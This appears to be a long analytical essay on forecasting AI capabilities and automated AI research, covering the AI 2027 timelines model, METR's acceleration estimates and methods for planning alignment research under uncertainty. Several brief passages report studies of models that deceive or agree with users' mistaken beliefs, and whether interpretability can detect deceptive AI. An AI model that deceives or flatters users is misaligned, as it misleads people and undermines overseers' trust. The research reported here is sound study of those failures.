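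Of the four explanations, growing resources probably account for most of the error in forecasts for 2026, but they are a poor guide to exact dates. Greenblatt took the possibility of a jump seriously because he knew reinforcement learning was expanding, but the jump came about six months late.

### Ways around a blocker

A field can also reach a milestone without clearing the blocker that researchers expected. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes an earlier belief that programmers would have to explicitly build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. Language models start with no dictionary and learn to represent meaning by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. A team working on hand-built meanings could have been years behind schedule when language models made its project unnecessary.

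AI systems were solving open mathematics problems within months of reaching very high scores on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. Todd had expected a larger gap between those problems and ones that need a new idea. Either the need for new ideas was a much smaller blocker than he thought, or the systems found a way past it.

Because of these detours, forecasts that add up the time needed to clear each expected blocker, such as some forecasts of fully automated AI research, are liable to be too long. But the evidence for how often detours happen is anecdotal. People remember the obstacles that turned out not to matter, and nobody has counted how many expected blockers actually delayed a field.

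### Which milestones people score

Forecasters mostly score milestones that are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of this kind. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a program can supply for code and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years. The forecast covered only tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, and the predicted task length fell to hours or days at 90% reliability.

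The same models look less advanced on other work. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard for an employee, not even the two that led Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

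In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and at work is enormous. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since some requests at work are impossible as written. If 15% of them are, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80%. But even if the gap were much smaller, a benchmark milestone could arrive years before the practical ability people associate with it.

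The choice of forecasts also affects how accurate forecasters appear. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold, and most of the ones it has settled have failed. Long-range forecasts, by contrast, can look too slow even when they are correct. Suppose experts correctly give 2040 as the median date for each of 100 milestones, and three happen to arrive by 2026. Someone scoring the forecasts in 2026 can judge only those three, because the other 97 are censored observations. All three forecasts will look far too slow. The 2054 forecast for mathematics is open to this objection, because nobody could have scored it in 2026 if it had been right or too early.

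Questions with a fixed date avoid that bias, since they resolve whether progress is fast or slow. In the survey for 2025, the results of such questions on benchmarks were mixed. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2026 also had a fixed date, and it was too low by a factor of about three. Selection makes early arrival look more common than it is, but it can't explain the 2026 errors.

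## Forecasting automated AI research by adding up obstacles

Some forecasters estimate when AI will take over AI research by listing what AI still cannot do, estimating how long each obstacle will last, and adding up the times, much as a team plans a project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario based on such a forecast, describes month by month how AI might become superhuman. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, as happens when delays have a long tail.

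*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the model behind the scenario. The model predicts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer. The system does not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

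### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. The forecasters chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real work, but raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were not the best engineers. Lifland's 80% range for the figure was one month to 1,200 years.

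The starting doubling time was 4.5 months. Both forecasters gave a 40–45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. These are the resulting waits, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
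| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's much higher requirement adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant but only 8 if it shrinks, so the choice of curve matters more than the requirement. The model then adds about four months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have AI models internally before they release them.

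### Adding up the gaps

Lifland prefers the second method, which starts when AI agents reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best human on its research-engineering tasks. The forecasters call this saturation. They then estimate the time needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with Lifland's 80% ranges in brackets:

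| What AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete software tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
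| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Close any other gaps | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last gap is a 5.5-month allowance for unknown obstacles, which Kahneman and Tversky thought planners usually neglect. Nobody can check whether that is enough time.

Most of the other figures also rest on judgment. For work without ready-made tests, Lifland guessed how many months of progress agents would lose without one kind of feedback on RE-Bench. Lifland then scaled the guess up because real work offers even less feedback, and down because closing earlier gaps would have solved part of the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini combined the guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed "roughly right". The reason given for the specialisation estimate is that specialisation "feels a little harder than parallel projects".

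Adding the medians is only a shortcut for the model's method, which is to draw a value for each gap from a skewed distribution, add the values, and repeat this thousands of times. If all seven of Lifland's distributions are log-normal, the mean total is about 140 months, more than three times the sum of the medians.

The draws are also correlated, at 0.7, so a run with one slow gap tends to have several. This makes sense because a weakness in long-term planning could slow progress on most of the gaps at once. If the draws were perfectly correlated, Lifland's 80% range for the total would be 6 months to almost 25 years. Independent draws would give a much narrower range.

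### A sensitivity test

In the model, AI also speeds up its own development. Half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. At saturation, algorithms improve about 1.17 times as fast as in 2024. Lifland expects them to improve 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrives, with the rate rising exponentially in between. AI does not speed up the growth in computing power, so overall progress at that point is (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. With these median estimates, 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace take about 22 calendar months.

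The table below shows how the forecast dates change when all of Lifland's gap times are multiplied by the same number and the assumed speed-ups stay fixed. The dates assume saturation in October 2026, roughly the middle of Lifland's range.

| Gap times multiplied by | Months of progress needed | Calendar months | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.3 | 11 | September 2027 |
| 1 (as published) | 42.5 | 22 | August 2028 |
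| 1.3 | 55.3 | 28 | February 2029 |
| 2 | 85 | 43 | May 2030 |

The unchanged sum gives a date a few months before the full model's median of December 2028, so the shortcut is reasonably close. A multiplier of 1.3 matches the average software overrun, and 0.5 is nearer to what happened with some recent AI milestones. The multipliers are not estimates of the forecasters' bias, and nobody has a record of past forecasts of this kind that would show which one to use. The test is not extreme, since Jurkovic's total is 0.8 times Lifland's and FutureSearch's is 1.8 times Lifland's.

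The assumed speed-up matters about as much as the gaps. If a superhuman coder made algorithms improve only 3 times as fast instead of 8.5, the published gaps would take about 30 months to close instead of 22.

### The dispute over the model

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), which mainly criticizes the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. One reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder.

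The curve may still be a fair approximation over a short period, but other curves also fit the data. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well, yet by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The equation for AI speed-ups, when run backwards, implies that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated a speed-up of between 3% and 30% from AI tools.

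The gap method had a different weakness. Its write-up describes fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when they will saturate, but the code never uses the fit. The forecasters instead entered their own date ranges, and Jurkovic's most likely date was months earlier than any in the fitted curve's 80% range. Lifland said the fit had informed the estimates. titotal at first called the write-up false, then withdrew the charge because a table listed the forecasters' dates. He still maintained that the write-up gave the wrong impression.

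Lifland checked the critique before it was published and accepted parts of it, including that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. But he still considered the model the least bad available, and thought that publishing it let others criticise and build on it. Other writers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

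Later results give a rough check on the curves. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours by April 2026, and the superexponential curve gives 2.4 hours. Agents had reached about 3 hours by then, so even the superexponential curve, which titotal considered unjustified, was slightly too slow. But a constant doubling time of 3.6 months fits just as well, so this doesn't show that growth was superexponential. METR also changed its tasks during that period.

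### Later, then earlier

Lifland's revision of the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, first moved the forecast dates later. The median went from August 2027 to February 2029 for the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the gap method. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, which added 13 months to one method's forecast and 8 to the other's. Only the first gap in Lifland's list is longer than 13 months, so an error in the structure of such a model can matter more than an error in almost any single estimate.

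*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% when more data came in. Those paces correspond to overrun ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, bringing Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This definition drops the superhuman coder's requirement of 30 times the speed, so the dates for the two are not directly comparable.

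By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up software engineers. They estimated how long the gain in speed takes to double, counting engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI as a gain of 0.5. This method needs no list of gaps, but it needs a good measurement of the speed-up, which METR's trials with developers showed is hard to get.

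### METR's assessment and the November update

METR next measured progress across a whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

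The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast.

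METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

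Five days later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which took METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The group now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%.

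| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

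Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but the methods are not independent. Several use Anthropic's data, and one relies on staff estimates of their own speed-up. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overstated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. The simple extrapolations assume that AI will keep overcoming obstacles at about the recent rate. Because none of them lists the remaining obstacles, they would miss one that is much harder than the previous ones.

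The 1.7 is also uncertain. Taking 80% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and 1.3 for the figure that includes all developers. A speed-up of 1.3 would have differed much less from what the August model predicted. But Lifland and colleagues found that extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027, even if AI speeds up research no further. The forecast depends heavily on METR's assessment, but not only on the 1.7.

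Errors in estimated task lengths affect METR's result only indirectly, because the index is based on scores rather than hours. The 1.9 is a ratio between two rates of growth, so it would stay the same if every point on the index represented half as much progress as METR thought. But if only the recent points were inflated, by a quarter for example, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. Real research could also be speeding up less than the index, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

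The unit of progress also matters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of forecasts, measures progress by growth in effective compute, which is how many times the older model's computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute grew fourfold. Two forecasters could agree that effective compute will keep growing at the same rate and still disagree about how much more useful the models will become.

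### OpenAI's results by task length

OpenAI has published evidence closer to daily research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these shares into rough time horizons. If the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, agents would succeed half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies a doubling about every five months. These horizons are far below METR's horizon of about a working week, probably because real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks and people often stepped in to help.

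The task lengths are estimates, and errors in them would change the results as follows:

| Error in the estimated lengths | March horizon | October horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Twice the true length in both months | 25 minutes | 1.1 hours | 2.6 times |
| Accurate in March, twice the true length in October | 51 minutes | 1.1 hours | 1.3 times |

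As with METR's time horizons, a constant error leaves the growth unchanged, but an error that grew during the year could account for most of the apparent improvement. There is no direct evidence that the error grew, and OpenAI used the same updated method for both months. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to hand over the tasks agents do well, success would rise even with the same agents. The true improvement would be larger than it looks if researchers instead began assigning more ambitious tasks.

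The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to serve models to users.

### The work that remains

Suppose AI handles a share p of research work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it s times as fast. If people do the rest at the old speed, and none of the work overlaps, the whole project speeds up by:

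speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If AI speeds up 80% of a project (p) by a factor of 10 (s), that part takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%. The project then takes 28% as long, which is a speed-up of about 3.6.

| Share AI handles | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
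|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Lowering the share from 80% to 70% cuts the speed-up from 3.6 to 2.7. At 70%, even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 3.3, still below the original 3.6. A forecaster who overlooks a few blockers that only people can clear could therefore expect research to go much faster than it will. In the Marin run, for example, AI might have written each attempted fix in minutes, but the team would still have had to train for thousands of steps to see whether the spikes came back.

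OpenAI's staff place roughly this much value on their agents. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them. If the smaller team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, each remaining person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. With s = 10, the formula gives a 1.7-fold speed-up when AI handles about 44% of the work. The comparison is loose because respondents may have considered the quality of their work as well as its speed.

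Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic because it assumes that every project keeps the same mix of work. If AI makes experiments take little time or effort, researchers can run more of them and spend less time choosing which to run. Economists often model this kind of substitution with a formula that would make the overall speed-up s^p, where p is the share of work that AI accelerates and s is how much faster that work gets. The remaining work would still reduce the overall speed-up, but it would not set an upper limit. With s = 10, the overall speed-up is 6.3 if p is 80% and 5.0 if p is 70%.

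AI may also do the remaining work itself. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. Raising p from 80% to 95% would nearly double the speed-up. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

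This reply is a strong objection to a forecast that holds p constant, but weaker evidence that p will soon reach 100%. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the least likely to remain unautomated. In September, people at OpenAI still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. A blocker with an unknown cause might need that kind of judgment, or a thousand agents trying different fixes might solve it quickly. More agents help less if they all try similar ideas.

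Researchers disagreed about this well before the 2026 results. The AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 mostly expected coding and debugging to drive automation in the following years, but differed widely on how far it would go. The *AI 2027* estimates are similarly split. FutureSearch's total is 42 months longer than Jurkovic's, and two gaps account for 27 of those months: the allowance for unknown obstacles and working without ready-made tests.

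## Alignment research goals with dates, and how to plan around uncertain estimates

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI can take over AI research in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, alignment researchers may have little time left for unsolved problems. AI companies often give dates for new capabilities but rarely for alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a dated alignment goal, but both are hard to score.

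### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team's aim, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (July 2023), was to "solve alignment for superintelligent AIs in four years". It planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do research about as well as a human, then use that AI to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

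OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave it that computing power. TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe* cites a CNBC report that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Sutskever was leaving, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

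The four years run until July 2027, so the deadline has not passed. The team worked on the problem for about ten months, so its work is a censored observation, which shows only that the problem takes longer than that to solve. If Fortune's sources are right, the team also never had the resources the plan was based on. A miss in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about how well Leike and Sutskever could predict research.

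It is also unclear whether the goal would count as met once the AI researcher works, or only once it has solved the rest of the problem. Nobody had a superintelligent system to test a solution on.

### Anthropic's interpretability goal

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, not just its answers. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can steer it. He also sets a goal for interpretability research, which VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

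"By 2027" could mean before the year starts, which is weeks away, or before it ends. The goal gives no figure for "reliably", and checking "most" would require counting all the problems in a model, including those nobody has found. Anthropic could plant known problems in models and count how many its researchers detect, but planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. The score would also have to penalise false alarms, because otherwise a method that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

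A method could detect most problems and still miss deception, which may be the problem that matters most. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The researcher who wrote the post used to think it was.

Both goals, like OpenAI's date for its research intern, are closer to targets than estimates because neither company gave a probability. Outsiders could score a goal such as "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2027, a team using only interpretability tools will find at least 40 of 50 planted problems, with no more than five false alarms."

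### Ten alignment failures that AI agents reduced

Some alignment work has moved quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and helping with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and used the model's benchmark scores to decide what to try next.

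For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved on the untrained model, even on a benchmark they had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so it is probably too high.

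The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer online account of the same work, that the full system closed 23–29% of the gap to a perfect score on tests of whether a model agrees with mistaken users. The fixes may also have made models worse at following instructions. Scores on that skill fell under all ten chosen methods, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases. The check for lost abilities missed these drops because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

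Nobody forecast how long these ten problems would take, so the study gives no overrun ratios. It does show that elapsed time can fall to hours when a program can score every attempt.

AI systems seem less able to choose which research to do. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies it matched the researchers' choice on only about 4 of the other 18.

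The 77% measures agreement between people, who may agree on a proposal that would fail. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The result is weak evidence about how well AI could judge proposals with more time and resources.

### Correcting estimates with past outcomes

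A team planning work on a blocker can use records of its earlier estimates to correct new ones. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from outside alignment research. In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen checks twelve recommended practices against studies of software, forecasting and human judgment. Nobody has tested the whole set on alignment research.

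The team should start by writing down a median estimate, its unit, and the test that will decide whether the blocker is cleared. It should then log the result, including time spent on anything it abandons. According to the studies Jørgensen reviews, learning only that the last estimate was 30% too low does little to improve the next one. This feedback does help people judge how uncertain their estimates are. Notes on what caused a delay improve accuracy more, although in very uncertain work there may be little to learn even from those.

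Managers should avoid attaching large rewards or punishments to the log. Pressure to be accurate tends to make difficult judgments worse and gives a team a reason to declare a blocker cleared too early.

#### Choosing a reference class

The next step is to look up how long comparable problems took. Jørgensen describes a study of Canadians who expected a tax refund and usually filed about two weeks before the deadline. They predicted that they would file a month before the deadline that year, but again filed about two weeks before it. They could have made an almost perfect forecast from their own past filing dates.

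A blocker has no obvious record of comparable cases. People often pick the most similar project they remember and copy its duration, which gives a poor estimate if that project went unusually well. In one software study, people were good at finding similar projects but poor at adjusting for the differences. Estimates were most accurate when people chose the comparison project and a simple formula adjusted for size.

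To predict how long a training instability will take to fix, a lab could multiply its initial estimate by the median ratio of actual to estimated time across all the instabilities it has faced, not just the most memorable one. It should choose this reference class before looking at the times, or it may pick whichever class gives a convenient answer. A problem like aligning superintelligence has no good reference class. Kahneman and Tversky had the same difficulty finding one for a cure for leukaemia. An interval that reflects the uncertainty in such a problem may be too wide to plan with.

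#### Setting a range

Estimators usually set their ranges too narrow, as the software records showed, so past errors are a better starting point for a range. If a team has logged 19 comparable blockers and the next one resembles them, there is a 90% chance that its overrun ratio (actual time divided by estimated time) will fall between the smallest and largest of the 19. The new ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and only the first and last places are outside the range. If the old ratios run from 0.4 to 5, a three-month estimate becomes a range of 1.2 to 15 months.

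If the team abandoned even one of those 19 blockers, the largest ratio is unknown, so the range has no upper limit. The team can still state a lower limit, or a narrower range with a lower probability.

A team without a log can change how it asks about uncertainty. People usually choose the minimum and maximum themselves and claim to be 90% sure. Jørgensen recommends fixing the range first, for example at half and double the estimate, and then asking how likely the actual time is to fall inside it. This made people's confidence more realistic on a set of software maintenance tasks. With the illustrative distribution from the opening section, which has a median ratio of 1.2 and a σ of 0.7, the chance of falling between half and double the estimate is about 66%.

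#### Listing the subtasks

A list of subtasks shows what the work involves, but adding up their times tends to give an optimistic total because people forget activities. Estimating the whole project from similar past ones avoids this problem but is little help in planning the work. Jørgensen recommends making both estimates independently, so that neither anchors the other. A large gap between them is a reason to look for more information. If the gap is small, the team can average them.

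Checklists can reduce forgotten work. In one medical study, a checklist brought general radiologists up to the level of specialists in reading mammograms, but Jørgensen found no study that measured how checklists affect software estimates. Self-criticism seems to help less. Thirteen software professionals who listed reasons why their own estimates might be wrong raised those estimates by only 10% on average.

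#### Estimating again

Anchoring affects revised estimates too, even when people are told to ignore the original figure. A team should therefore get new estimates from someone who hasn't seen that figure. It should re-estimate at fixed dates and whenever it learns something important, such as the cause of a failure. Waiting until the originally estimated time has run out leaves less time to change the plan.

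### Putting likely failures first

If every part of a project has to succeed, the order of the parts affects how much work the team wastes when one fails. Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per unit of time. People often start with the easy parts, then discover that the hard part is impossible and have to discard the work they've done. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because a quick test of a fairly safe part may be worth doing first.

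Steinhardt's example has an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard task that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If a failure shows only at the end of a task, the expected times are:

| Order | Calculation in minutes | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task first | 30 + 0.9 × 240 | 246 minutes |
| Hard task first | 240 + 0.4 × 30 | 252 minutes |

The easy task should go first, but only just. If the hard task took two hours instead of four, it should go first.

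In practice, signs of failure often appear earlier. Steinhardt models this by assuming that a doomed task is equally likely to reveal itself in any minute. A task that takes time t and succeeds with probability p then has this failure rate:

failure rate = ln(1/p) / t

The team does the tasks in order from the highest rate to the lowest. The easy task has a rate of 0.21 per hour and the hard one 0.23, so the hard task now goes first. Both methods give the same order when the difference is larger. For example, a two-hour task with a 65% chance of success should come well before a 12-hour task with a 90% chance.

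Steinhardt introduces the rate partly because comparing every possible order becomes impractical with many tasks. But if the tasks succeed or fail independently, a planner can find the best order without that comparison by dividing each task's chance of failure by its time and sorting from high to low. This works even when failures show only at the end of a task.

Research teams can save a lot of time by starting with the blocker they are least likely to solve. For example, a project might have four blockers that each need 4.6 months of work on average. Three have a 95% chance of being solvable, and the fourth has a 50% chance. If the team leaves the fourth until last, it will spend about 17 months on average before it finishes or gives up. Starting with the fourth cuts the average to about 11 months. The project has a 43% chance of success in either order.

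Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, so Steinhardt sorts tasks into rough categories. Time estimates improved more with practice. After Steinhardt logged predicted and actual times for small tasks, the estimates were off by about 30% on average, though some were off by much more. Steinhardt also went from over a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months, but made other changes at the same time, so this is only weak evidence for the method.

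A team can often test whether part of a project is feasible without completing it. Before preparing a large dataset, it might check a few thousand examples by hand. It could also temporarily replace a difficult component with one that is given the right answers. For example, a lab that wants to stop a model from lying by training it against a lie detector could first train it on cases where the lab already knows which statements are lies. If training with perfect labels does not stop the lying, a better detector will not help.

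### When to abandon an approach

One failed experiment is weak evidence against an approach. If a method has three steps with ten options each, there are 1,000 combinations, and one failure rules out only one of them, but knowing why it failed might rule out hundreds. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, which was already present in data from the first couple of weeks.

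A good reason to stop is therefore an argument that no version of the approach can work. Pessimism alone is not enough, and Steinhardt treats it as a prompt to look for such an argument. A team may not find one, so it also needs a date for reconsidering the approach.

Researchers can use the estimate to set that date. Suppose an approach has a 10% chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, the time it takes follows the illustrative distribution for a three-month estimate. If the blocker is still open after six months, the chance that the approach is impossible rises to 32%, and after nine months it rises to 54%.

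Whether a team should continue with its current approach depends on the alternative. After six months of work, the current approach has a 40% chance of clearing the blocker in the next three months, compared with 36% for a new approach that looks as promising as the current one did at the start. After nine months, the current approach's three-month chance has fallen to 25%, and the team should probably switch. If the team can wait six months for a result instead of three, switching is already the better choice at the six-month point. These figures assume the team has learned only that the blocker is still open.

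### Four three-month blockers

If an alignment team must clear four blockers in sequence and estimates three months for each, its plan adds up to a year. Under the illustrative distribution, each blocker takes a median of 3.6 months and a mean of 4.6, so the project takes 18.4 months on average.

The chance of finishing on time also depends on how much the errors have in common. In the middle column below, half of the variance in the logarithms of the overrun ratios comes from a cause that affects all four blockers equally:

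| | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, in months | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Median time, in months | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Chance of finishing within 12 months | 17% | 31% | 40% |
| Chance of finishing within 18 months | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Chance of taking more than 36 months | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Time with a 90% chance of being enough | 28 months | 32 months | 35 months |

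As with the 100 software tasks, shared errors leave the mean unchanged but make a very long delay more likely. Here they also make finishing on time more likely. A shortage of computing power or a mistaken theory of why models deceive people could cause shared errors.

Shared errors also make the first result more informative about the remaining blockers. If the first blocker takes nine months instead of three, the other three will take a total of 13.8 months on average if errors are independent, 20.5 if half the variance is shared, and 27 if all of it is. A team that keeps its original estimates would allow only nine. To know how much to adjust, the team would need records from several past projects, because it can't tell from a single project how much that project's errors have in common with those of others.

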